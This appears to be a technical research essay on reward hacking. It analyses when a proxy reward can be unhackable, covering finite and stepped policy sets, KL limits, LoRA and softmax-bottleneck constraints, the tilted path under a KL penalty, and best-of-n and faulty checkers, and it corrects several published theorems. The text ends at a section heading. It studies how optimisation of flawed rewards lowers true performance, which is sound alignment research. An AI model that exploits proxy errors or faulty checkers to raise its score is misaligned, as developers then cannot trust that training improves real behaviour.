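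Geometry explains the number. A policy here has two free action probabilities, so the visit counts of the four policies are four points in a plane. A reward ranks the points by how far they lie along some direction in that plane. Turn the direction through a full circle, and any two points tie twice, whenever the direction is at right angles to the line that joins them. Six pairs make 12 ties, which divide the circle into 12 arcs, and each arc has its own ordering. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, derived a formula for any number of points and dimensions, which also counts the ways an art judge can rank paintings by weighted averages of their attributes. (The count of 12 assumes that no two of the six joining lines are parallel. The corners of a square have only eight orderings.)

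Each arc has a tie at each end, so each of the 12 orderings has exactly two non-trivial simplifications. Suppose two rewards differ only in what the agent earns for staying in the right room.

| | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the left room | 0 | 0 |
| Moving from left to right | 3 | 3 |
| Moving from right to left | 2 | 2 |
| Staying in the right room | 1.2 | 1 |
| **Expected reward J** | | |
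| Always go left | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 1.2 | 1 |
| Always go right | 3.3 | 3 |
| Switch | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ties the two worst policies and keeps the rest of the order, so it is a simplification. A different proxy could tie the two best policies instead. No proxy can tie the middle two, "stay" and "always go right", without reversing the order of another pair.

The third theorem of Skalse and colleagues gives a general test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists. A simplification must keep every tie, and each tie rules out one direction in which the proxy could distinguish between policies. Parallel ties rule out the same direction and count once. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if the policies differ in at least two independent directions beyond those ruled out. In that case, the reward can be changed continuously into its negative without breaking any ties, and the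 reward at which the first new tie appears is the simplification. If only one direction remains, the only possible change is to multiply the reward by a constant, and new ties appear only when the constant is zero.

The two-state policies differ in two directions, so a reward without ties has a non-trivial simplification, but a reward with one tie does not. The robot's policies differ in three directions, one for each room. The true reward (1, 1, 1) ties the attic with the bedroom and the bedroom with the kitchen, which leaves only one direction. It therefore has no non-trivial simplification, although it does form an unhackable pair with (1, 1, 0).

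This test needs the same correction as the theorem on unhackable pairs. The total should be the number of independent differences between policies, but Skalse and colleagues count independent sets of visit counts, which gives one more. Their third corollary therefore wrongly implies that any two policies with different rewards allow a non-trivial simplification.

### What happens when the robot can randomise

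The proxy (1, 1, 0) becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, and even a tiny change of policy is enough to hack it. Suppose the robot's base policy is to clean each room with probability 0.5, independently of the others.

| | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy J | True J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| New policy | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 1.46 |

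The new policy raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.04. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.0052 nats, with 0.0002 from the attic and 0.0050 from the kitchen. So two reward functions that are unhackable on the eight deterministic policies are hackable in a KL ball of radius 0.0052 nats around the base policy.

The randomising robot can neglect the kitchen for a much smaller proxy gain than the full point the deterministic robot needs.

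Between these cases are robots that can randomise only in steps. Suppose each probability must be a multiple of 1/N, which gives (N + 1)³ policies, and let the proxy be (1, 1, c) with c at most 1. A change that cuts the kitchen by n steps and raises the attic and bedroom by m steps in total changes the proxy by m − cn steps and the true reward by m − n steps. It is a hack if m lies strictly between cn and n. The most dangerous case is n = N with m = N − 1, so the pair is unhackable exactly when

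c ≥ 1 − 1/N.

With N = 1 the robot is deterministic and the proxy can ignore the kitchen. With N = 2 the kitchen must be worth at least half a point, and with N = 100 at least 0.99. As the steps get finer, the first tie in the proof comes after a smaller reduction in the kitchen's reward. Without steps there is no first tie, since any reduction reverses the ranking of some pair, so only c = 1, the true reward, remains.

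The size of the KL ball matters on a finite grid, unlike in the continuous set. Suppose N = 100 and the robot must stay within 0.0053 nats of the base policy. When the other two probabilities together rise by one step less than the kitchen's falls, the kitchen's can fall by at most 8 steps. A kitchen reward of 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, is therefore enough to prevent hacking, whereas without the KL limit it would have to be 0.99. A KL limit can make a proxy unhackable if the policies inside the ball are few and far enough apart.

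### Greedy decoding

A language model becomes deterministic under greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. With only one prompt, comparing two such policies means comparing two answers, so a proxy is unhackable as long as it never reverses the order of two answers. For example, the earlier proxy that maps true rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 to 0, 1 and 1 is hackable when the model samples its answers, but not when it decodes greedily.

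But a real chatbot answers many prompts, and J averages over them. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has these three possible answers. A policy that gives the third answer to one prompt and the first answer to the other has the same J as one that tosses a coin between them, so the rounded proxy is hackable again.

The robot runs into the same problem if it serves 100 equally important houses and decides deterministically in each. The shares of kitchens, attics and bedrooms it cleans are all multiples of 1/100. A proxy that uses the same three rewards in every house must give the kitchen a reward of at least 0.99, as it must for a robot that randomises in steps of 0.01. With a million prompts, the steps are much finer.

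Greedy decoding also tends to conflict with a KL limit, because a policy that always gives the answer y has a KL divergence of −ln π₀(y) from the base policy. For a 200-token answer in which the base policy gives each token a probability of 0.6, this is about 102 nats. In RLHF, the KL limit or penalty normally applies to the policy that samples during training. A developer who switches to greedy decoding afterwards deploys a different policy, which may be far outside the ball.

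### A handful of checkpoints

Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, and deploy one of them. Ten checkpoints make a set with 45 pairs. Human evaluators could estimate the true reward of all ten and check whether the proxy ranks any pair in the opposite order. But the developer would then know which checkpoint is best and wouldn't need the proxy to choose one.

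The guarantee in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* covers even fewer policies, only two. People compare the behaviour of the trained policy with that of the reference policy, and the method adds a learned correction to the proxy, trains again and repeats. With only two policies, a proxy cannot be partly informative. The guarantee is that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true reward is at least as high as that of the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the comparisons contain no errors.

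Further training leads to policies that this guarantee does not cover. Optimising the repaired rewards for longer maintained or improved true performance in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually worsened it in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes.

### Weights with finite precision

Finite precision seems to make unhackable rewards possible more generally. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, so it can represent only finitely many policies. With or without a KL limit, these policies contain no open subset. Unless their visit counts all lie on one line, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. Taken literally, this argument applies to every model that runs on a digital computer.

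Joar Skalse doubts that the result for finite sets is much use in practice, because the unhackable proxy may differ only slightly from the original reward. The proof guarantees no more than that, since it stops at the first tie, which may come almost immediately. In the two-state example, the proxy gives 1 instead of 1.2 for staying in the right room and otherwise matches the true reward.

### How close the proxy must be

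Cover's geometry illustrates how little freedom remains in choosing an unhackable proxy. All the rewards that produce a given strict ordering of the policies form a cone, and a non-trivial proxy is unhackable exactly when it lies in the true reward's cone or on its boundary. For M policies in a plane, there are M(M − 1) cones if no two lines joining pairs of policies are parallel. The cones' average width is 30 degrees for four policies and 0.036 degrees for a hundred.

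A rough calculation extends this to any number of dimensions. Let θ be the angle between the two rewards, viewed as arrows, and suppose the difference between any two policies is equally likely to point in any direction. Only the part of this difference in the plane of the two arrows affects how the rewards rank the pair. The rewards disagree if it falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, so the probability of a reversal is 2θ/2π, or θ/π. There are about M²/2 pairs, so the expected number of reversals is about

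M² · θ / 2π.

To keep this below one, θ must be less than about 2π/M².

| Policies | Pairs | Angle at which one reversal is expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4 degrees |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.00036 degrees |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 0.00000000036 degrees |

For comparison, the proxy and the true reward in the earlier three-answer example are 60 degrees apart. At that angle, we would expect a proxy to reverse the order of 15 of the 45 pairs among ten checkpoints.

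This is a heuristic because real policies do not differ in random directions. Checkpoints from the same training run, for example, tend to differ systematically. A proxy will reverse fewer pairs than the formula predicts if it is accurate about those differences, and more if it is wrong about them.

The cleaning robot is an extreme exception. Its rewards (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are 35 degrees apart, so the formula θ/π predicts five or six reversals among the 28 pairs of deterministic policies, but there are none. The heuristic fails here because the policies form a regular grid, the corners of a cube. The 28 differences between them point in only 13 directions, counting opposites as one, and 12 of the pairs tie on at least one of the two rewards. Differences in random directions would almost never produce an exact tie. The finer grid with steps of 0.01 has about a million policies, but the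 proxy is already unhackable there at an angle of 0.27 degrees, which is nearly a billion times the angle in the table.

A language model's weights also lie on a grid when a computer stores them with finite precision. But the network computes its probabilities from the weights through many nonlinear steps, so there is no reason to expect the visit counts to form a regular grid too. If the heuristic is even roughly right for 10 to the power of 34 billion policies, the angle between the proxy and the true reward would have to be about 10 to the power of minus 67 billion. Even if a KL limit excluded all but one in a trillion of these policies, the exponent would hardly change.

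## The argument that a real model reaches only a thin part of the ball

The impossibility theorem needs a region in which a policy can change slightly in every direction. Training cannot change a neural network's policy in every direction, because it adjusts only the weights, and a policy contains far more probabilities than the network has weights. The policies that a network can reach therefore contain no open subset, with or without a KL limit, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* applies the theorem to the set of all policies near a base policy, whether or not a network can produce them.

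Nobody appears to have published this objection to the theorem. It is correct, but it gives a designer much less than it seems to.

### Counting dimensions

For a single prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the distribution over the first token has 99,999 free numbers. The second token has a separate distribution after each of the 100,000 first tokens, which adds about 10 billion more. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of weights in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, as 7,615,487,488. So by the second token, the policy has more free numbers than the model has weights. By the third, it has more than a model with a trillion weights. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the policy has 10^5000 − 1 free numbers.

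A smooth map cannot spread 7.6 billion dimensions over a region with more dimensions than that. The reachable policies form a surface with no volume, like a sheet of paper in a room. (Smoothness matters, because a curve that is merely continuous can fill a square.)

### The output layer

The last layer of a language model also restricts which logits the model can produce. The network turns each prefix into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per token to get the logits. The logits therefore always lie in a d-dimensional subspace, however powerful the rest of the network is. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

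In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the bottleneck to estimate the embedding size of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo from its outputs. Their estimate was about 4,096, against a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Once they know the subspace, they can calculate every token's probability from the probabilities of about 4,096 tokens. So as long as W stays fixed, the next-token distribution can move in only about 4% of the directions open to a general policy.

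The distributions at different prefixes are also related to each other. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) builds large tables of logits, with a row for each opening text and columns for the possible continuations. Tables with far fewer independent rows approximate these closely, and the softmax bottleneck does not explain why. The paper also generates continuations of a prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. These results support the idea of a thin set only loosely, because the approximation is never exact and describes the outputs of one trained model at a time, whereas the objection concerns all the models that training could produce.

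Other results suggest that the bottleneck restricts behaviour less than the 4% figure implies. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that a model with the bottleneck can still make any token the most likely, so in theory the bottleneck does not affect greedy decoding. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) finds that a model limited only by the bottleneck could match the next-token frequencies in real text much better than even the largest models in the study did by the end of training, though this might not hold for a larger sample of text.

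### Fine-tuning a handful of numbers

Developers often fine-tune far fewer numbers than the model has weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze each weight matrix W and train a correction BA that is added to it, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries in total than W. The rank is the number of columns in B. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, rank 1 leaves about 3 million numbers to train.

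Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The company attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides, perhaps one bit per answer when the reward only marks the answer right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each would then provide 320,000 bits, which the rank-1 LoRA's 3 million parameters can easily store.

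Morris and colleagues went much further with TinyLoRA, which changes the weights only along fixed random directions and shares the trained numbers across layers. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training 120 raised it to 95%. On six harder or broader tests, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

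| What can vary | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Any policy for one prompt, answers up to 1,000 tokens | about 10^5000 |
| All weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.6 billion |
| Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B | about 3 million |
| Smallest TinyLoRA run that reached 91% | 13 |

A designer could therefore choose a very thin policy set and lose little performance. A low rank may also keep the policy near its starting point. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 1 to 3 billion weights using LoRA and no KL penalty. They found that the policy drifted further at higher ranks, but they call these results exploratory. Staying near the starting point does not make a proxy unhackable, and it is not yet known whether limiting the policy to a few directions would.

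### Two thin sets with different answers

Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset. In one, a proxy is a non-trivial simplification, meaning that it only adds ties. In the other, the same proxy is hackable.

Both examples use three deterministic policies, which we can think of as three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt. Let their true rewards be 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the proxy raise C's reward to 0.5, tying it with B.

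The first set contains A and every random mixture of B and C. All the mixtures earn 0.5 on the proxy, and A earns 1. A also earns more than every mixture under the true reward, so the proxy never reverses a ranking.

The formula printed for the second set repeats the first by mistake, but the figure caption describes two policies X and Y that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. A set that fits the caption contains all mixtures of A with B and all mixtures of A with C. Let X be half A and half C, and let Y be 20% A and 80% B.

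| | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| X (half A, half C) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Y (20% A, 80% B) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both sets consist of line segments and points inside a triangle, so neither has any area. The lack of an open subset therefore doesn't by itself determine whether unhackable rewards are possible. Skalse and colleagues say their account of infinite policy sets "remains incomplete", and they give no general test.

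### A small step in the weights

A neural network's reachable policies form a thin set, with no open region of policies inside it, but its weights vary continuously. J₁, J₂ and the KL divergence from the base policy are all smooth functions of the weights. Any small enough change to the base weights therefore keeps the policy inside a given KL ball, so the ball corresponds to an open region of weights.

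The local inversion lemma in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns steps in policy space, but its proof needs only smooth functions on an open region, so it also works for weights. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the proxy J₁ and the true reward J₂ with respect to the weights, both nonzero. If they point in different directions, a small step along g₁/|g₁| − g₂/|g₂| raises J₁ and lowers J₂, as in the short proof for whole answers. The policies before and after the step form a hacking pair, and the network can reach both.

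With a single trainable number, two gradients point in the same direction whenever they have the same sign. This leaves a designer a lot of freedom, which is why a single path of training needs separate treatment. With n trainable numbers, the gradients must satisfy n − 1 equations at every setting inside the ball. That is 12 equations for the TinyLoRA run, which trains 13 numbers, and more than 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning.

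A toy output layer with four tokens and an embedding of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, shows how this works.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | h₁ | h₂ | −h₁ | −h₂ |
| True reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Proxy P | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Proxy Q | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

A general policy for four tokens has three free numbers. This layer can produce only the policies on a curved surface, where the product of the first and third tokens' probabilities equals the product of the second and fourth tokens' probabilities. The base policy has h₁ = h₂ = 0 and gives every token a probability of 0.25.

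Proxy P is hackable at the base. Lowering h₂ to −0.1 raises the proxy from 0.45 to 0.46 and lowers the true reward from 0.45 to 0.44, and this change has a KL divergence of only 0.0025 nats from the base.

Proxy Q does better at the base, where its gradient is identical to that of the true reward, but at h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, which is 0.22 nats away, the two gradients are about 5 degrees apart. A smaller ball would not solve the problem, because the probabilities are analytic functions of h₁ and h₂, so their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. If the gradients were parallel throughout even a tiny region, they would be parallel everywhere, which the 5-degree gap rules out. The same argument applies to a full network built from analytic functions, but not to one with hard switches between components.

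TinyLoRA's directions are random, so there is no reason to expect the gradients of the two rewards to agree along them. With one random direction, the rewards agree at the starting point with a probability of about 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the original gradients. If θ is 60 degrees, the probability is about two in three. With two or more random directions, gradients that were not already parallel almost never become parallel.

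If the gradients point the same way throughout some region, and neither is zero there, the rewards rank nearby policies identically, by the constant-J₁ path argument in the second proof of the theorem. Policies far apart need a separate check, because a path of constant J₁ may not connect them. The conclusion doesn't apply to Skalse's first set, because the proxy is constant on the mixtures of B and C, and A is a separate piece. In a network built from analytic functions, a proxy that is constant throughout a region of weights is constant everywhere, and therefore trivial.

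A thin set can therefore make more pairs of rewards equivalent, at least locally, but it does not restore the proxy a designer would most want, one that leaves out some distinctions and never reverses any.

### Reward errors that no reachable policy can reveal

Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an error e(y) for each answer y. If the average error is the same under every reachable policy, it shifts J by the same amount for all of them, so the two rewards are equivalent even if they differ on individual answers.

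The formula for the policy gradient, which training algorithms use to update the weights, shows what this requires. For one prompt it is

∇J = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇ln π(y).

The last factor gives how much each weight changes the log-probability of the answer y. Its average over the policy's own answers is zero, so only the correlation between these effects and the reward matters. An error in the reward is harmless if it is uncorrelated with the effect of every trainable weight, at every setting of the weights that training could reach.

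Thinness alone does not produce such errors. In the toy layer, a very large h₁ makes the first token almost certain, so the average error is essentially the error on that token. Large positive or negative values of h₁ and h₂ do the same for the other tokens. The average error can therefore stay constant only if all four tokens have the same error, which amounts to adding a constant to the reward. These large values lie far outside a small KL ball, but the argument still applies inside it because the average is analytic, so if it is constant inside the ball, it is constant everywhere. In larger models, the softmax bottleneck does not produce such errors either, if the embedding can vary freely and the model can make any token the most likely one.

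The toy layer hides nothing because its surface is curved, so it extends in all three directions of the policy space. A flat set, such as the mixtures of a few fixed policies, leaves some directions out. Suppose training can change only how often a system uses each of three fixed policies, which answer the same prompt with these probabilities.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer | J (true and proxy) |
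|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Policy 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Policy 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |

The proxy ranks the third and fourth answers in the wrong order, but the mixtures all give those answers equal probabilities, so the two rewards have the same J for every mixture. If a network could shift probability between the two answers, the pair of rewards would be hackable.

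Even here, an unhackable proxy must give the K fixed policies their true values, up to a common scale and offset. If it scored policy 3 at 0.45 and the other two correctly, the system could replace policy 3 with a mixture of 45% policy 1 and 55% policy 2, which would raise the proxy from 0.45 to 0.48 and lower the true reward from 0.50 to 0.48. As with a handful of checkpoints, a designer who measured the true values would no longer need the proxy, because no mixture beats the best single policy.

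A more useful case involves information missing from the prompt. Suppose 60% of the people who ask for a recipe want metric units and 40% want cups, and the prompt doesn't show which. The true reward is 1 for the units the user wants and 0 otherwise. A designer who knows only the overall shares could use a proxy that gives every metric recipe 0.6 and every recipe in cups 0.4. Every policy the model can reach has to treat these users alike, so it has the same J under both rewards.

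The designer can rely on this escape because it depends on what goes into the prompt, not on unknown properties of the weights. It stops working if the developer later adds user profiles to the prompt. A model that then gives all users their preferred units gets a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that gives everyone metric units gets 0.6 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

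Training may never expose other errors in the proxy reward, because the model has a limited number of weights and changing its behavior on one prefix also changes it on many others. But a designer could not identify those errors without knowing the true reward and every policy that training might reach. Using a low LoRA rank does not help, since it reduces the number of trainable directions but the designer still does not know whether the proxy and true rewards agree along them.

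### Base policies that exclude some answers

The remaining exception comes from the KL limit itself. Suppose the base policy uses truncated sampling, for example by keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each step and renormalising their probabilities. It then gives some answers zero probability, so every policy in the KL ball must exclude those answers too.

The KL ball now lies in a face of the policy space. With three possible answers, the policies form a triangle, and those that never give the third answer form one of its edges. A KL ball around a base policy on this edge lies entirely within the edge, so it has no area and contains no open subset of the triangle.

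The theorem still holds within the face. If we remove the excluded tokens from the list of actions and drop all prefixes that only they can produce, the base policy gives every remaining action a positive probability, as the proof of Skalse and colleagues requires. The ball also contains an open subset of the smaller policy space. A non-trivial unhackable proxy must therefore equal the true reward on the remaining answers, up to a positive scale and an offset for each prompt, but it can take any value on the excluded answers.

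This can prevent severe hacks. Suppose a string of repeated tokens is worthless, but a faulty reward model gives it 100 points, while ordinary answers earn between 0 and 1. If the base policy produces the string one time in a million, raising that to 1% adds about one point to the expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the base policy gives the string zero probability, any finite KL limit rules it out.

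A designer can use this escape deliberately without finding out which excluded answers the proxy gets wrong, but it depends on how they implement the truncation. Training code normally computes KL divergence from the full softmax probabilities, which are never zero, so truncating the samples afterwards does not create a face. Having the trained model drop its own least likely tokens is not enough either, because training can raise the probability of a token that the base policy would have dropped. The list of allowed tokens has to come from the base policy at every step, in training and in deployment, which means running two models instead of one.

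Allowing ten tokens at each of 200 steps still permits 10^200 answers, and the proxy has to be right about all of them. Truncation removes strings that contain a token with low probability under the base policy, such as repeated rare tokens. It is much less likely to remove a fluent wrong answer that a checker accepts, since every token in such an answer can have high probability under the base policy.

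## The argument that only the policies on the training path matter

A training run passes through a sequence of policies, and the developer deploys one of them. The strict definition of hackability compares all pairs of policies in the KL ball. A less demanding version compares only the policies that training visits, so a proxy is unhackable if the true reward never falls while the proxy reward rises during the run.

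*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse: the largest gap between proxy and true reward anywhere in a policy class, the gap at the policy an optimiser finds, and the largest fall in true reward during optimisation. An optimiser maximises the proxy reward, not the gap, so it may never come near the policies where the gap is widest.

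### The tilted path

Training with a KL penalty has an exact solution. For a base policy π₀ and a proxy R₁, it is

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · R₁(y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0 this is the base policy. As λ grows, probability moves towards answers with high proxy rewards, and the policy traces a curve called the tilted path.

To see why penalised training leads there, set λ = 1/β, where β is the penalty per nat. Substituting π_λ into the formula for KL divergence gives

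J₁(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z(λ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π_λ. With a weaker penalty, the best policy is further along the path. Because penalties and limits correspond, the best policy in a KL ball is also on the path, and it is further along for a larger ball. With many prompts, the formula applies to each prompt separately, with the same λ.

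The logarithm of an answer's probability changes with λ at the rate R₁(y) − J₁(π_λ). An answer therefore becomes more likely exactly when its proxy reward is above the current average. Multiplying this rate by π_λ(y) · R₂(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in true reward:

dJ₂/dλ = Cov(R₁, R₂), computed under π_λ.

The covariance is positive when answers with above-average proxy rewards tend to have above-average true rewards. The proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance, so it keeps rising unless all answers score the same. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the true reward stalls when its covariance with the proxy is zero and falls when the covariance is negative.

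With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model that gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones can correlate well with the true reward over a sample of answers to different prompts, yet have a negative covariance with it within every prompt. Optimisation would then lower the true reward from the start.

### When the true reward never falls

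Suppose we group the answers to a prompt by proxy score and compute the average true reward of each group. If this average rises with the score, the true reward never falls along the tilted path. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all answers in a group by the same factor, so the group averages stay the same for every λ. They therefore still rise with the score, and their covariance with it cannot be negative.

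Random errors in the proxy can satisfy this condition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, where the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. If the two have the same variance, each extra point of proxy score predicts an extra half point of true reward, so optimising the proxy raises the true reward half as much as the proxy score and never lowers it. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so they conclude that the errors of their reward models were not all of this kind.

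A perfectly calibrated reward model would also satisfy the condition, because the answers it scored at 0.7 would have an average true reward of 0.7. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use such a proxy in a theoretical model, scoring each answer at the average of its possible true rewards given the preference data. The expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward for every policy chosen using that data. But this equality holds only on average over the possible true rewards, so optimisation may still do harm under the actual one.

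### The three-answer example along the path

The earlier three-answer example does not satisfy the condition, because its true rewards, in order of rising proxy score, are 0.5, 0 and 1. The true reward still rises along the whole path. The last column of the table shows the result with the same proxy and base policy but true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three answers.

| λ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL (nats) | Proxy J | True J | J for the different true reward |
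|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.662 | 0.241 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.017 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At λ = 1 the true reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.71, and it keeps rising towards 1 as λ grows. The pair is hackable in every KL ball, but the harmful shift of probability from the third answer to the second never happens along the tilted path. The second answer's proxy reward of 0.5 is below the average of 0.65, so it loses probability from the start, and the first answer gains what the other two lose.

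No fall comes later, because the covariance stays positive. It equals p(1 − p)/2 − qr/4, where p, q and r are the probabilities of the three answers, and this is positive whenever p is between 1/9 and 1. Here p starts at 0.5 and only rises.

The proxy and the true reward rank all policies on the path identically, so they are equivalent on it. This agrees with the impossibility theorem. With finitely many answers, J₂ is an analytic function of λ, so it cannot be flat on one stretch of the path and rise on another. Non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the path must therefore be equivalent on it.

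But equivalence on a path is a much weaker condition than equivalence on an open set. Suppose the designer sets the proxy reward to 1 for the first answer and 0 for the third, and has to choose a value for the second. In a KL ball, only −1 works, because the proxy (1, −1, 0) is twice the true reward, minus one. On the tilted path from this base policy, any value from −1 to 1 works.

This freedom depends on the base policy. If the base gives the three answers with probabilities 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, the original true reward falls from 0.275 to 0.256 by λ = 1 and doesn't return to 0.275 until just after λ = 2. It also depends on the true reward, as the last column of the table shows. Both true rewards are at an angle of 60 degrees to the proxy, but one rises throughout, while the other peaks at about 0.57 and then falls below its starting value. A designer who knows only the proxy, the base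 policy and the angle can't tell which will happen.

### How often the true reward can turn

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and choose among sampled answers. Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, weighting each by exp(λ · score). The paper introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence from the base policy is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same expected proxy reward.

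Their theory assumes that no two answers have the same proxy score, and it replaces each score with its percentile among the base policy's answers. This doesn't change best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but tilting by percentile gives a different path from tilting by the raw score.

Their theorem covers families of policies in which stronger optimisation consistently favours higher-scoring answers. It states that any bounded true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. This leaves four possibilities:

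- The true reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls throughout.

Despite its name, the "inevitability of reward hacking" theorem allows the true reward to rise throughout optimisation. Wahi makes the same point with a proxy that overstates every true reward by a constant. Optimising this proxy never lowers the true reward.

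The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 60th and 80th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Along the path tilted by percentile, the expected true reward rises from 0.21 at λ = 0 to 0.29 at λ = 3, falls to 0.19 at λ = 15, and rises again to 0.39 at λ = 50. The proof takes a result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign and wrongly applies it to a function that changes with λ.

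The conclusion does hold on this path if the true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, has at most one turning point. Such a curve crosses any given level at most twice. Tilting cannot add crossings, so the expected true reward also crosses each level at most twice as λ grows, and therefore has at most one turning point.

Khalaf and colleagues predict the four patterns from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest percentiles. The slope at the top determines how the path ends, but the slope at the bottom can wrongly predict how it begins. When a path starts at the base policy, the covariance under that policy determines whether the expected true reward first rises or falls. For example, if the true reward rises over the lowest tenth of answers and falls steadily after that, their rule predicts a rise followed by a fall, but the expected true reward falls from the start.

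Their algorithm HedgeTune looks for the turning point by taking a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and solving for the setting where the true reward stops changing. For soft best-of-n, this is where the covariance reaches zero. If there are several turning points, the solution may be a trough or a lower peak, so a developer should also compare the true reward at other settings.

One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the highest-scoring answers. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward, and small proxy models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning recovered the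 peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was the unchanged base policy. Neither experiment trained a policy on the proxy, so the results cover policies on or near the ideal path but not the ones reinforcement learning produces.

### A faulty checker on the path

The tilted path is especially benign when an automated checker either accepts or rejects each answer. All accepted answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Li and colleagues point out that the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones therefore stays the same as in the base policy, however weak the KL penalty.

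The earlier checker that accepts one wrong answer is hackable in every KL ball, but accuracy still rises along the path, from 0.6 towards 0.86. The probability of that wrong answer also rises, from 0.1 towards 0.14. For any checker that never rejects a correct answer, the covariance on a prompt is the accuracy times the probability of rejection, so it cannot be negative.

For each prompt, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones stays constant. The share pooled over all prompts can still change, because tilting raises the acceptance rate more on some prompts than on others. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 0.057, so a developer who tracks only the pooled share could mistake the rise for a change in behaviour.

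### Steepest ascent and early stopping

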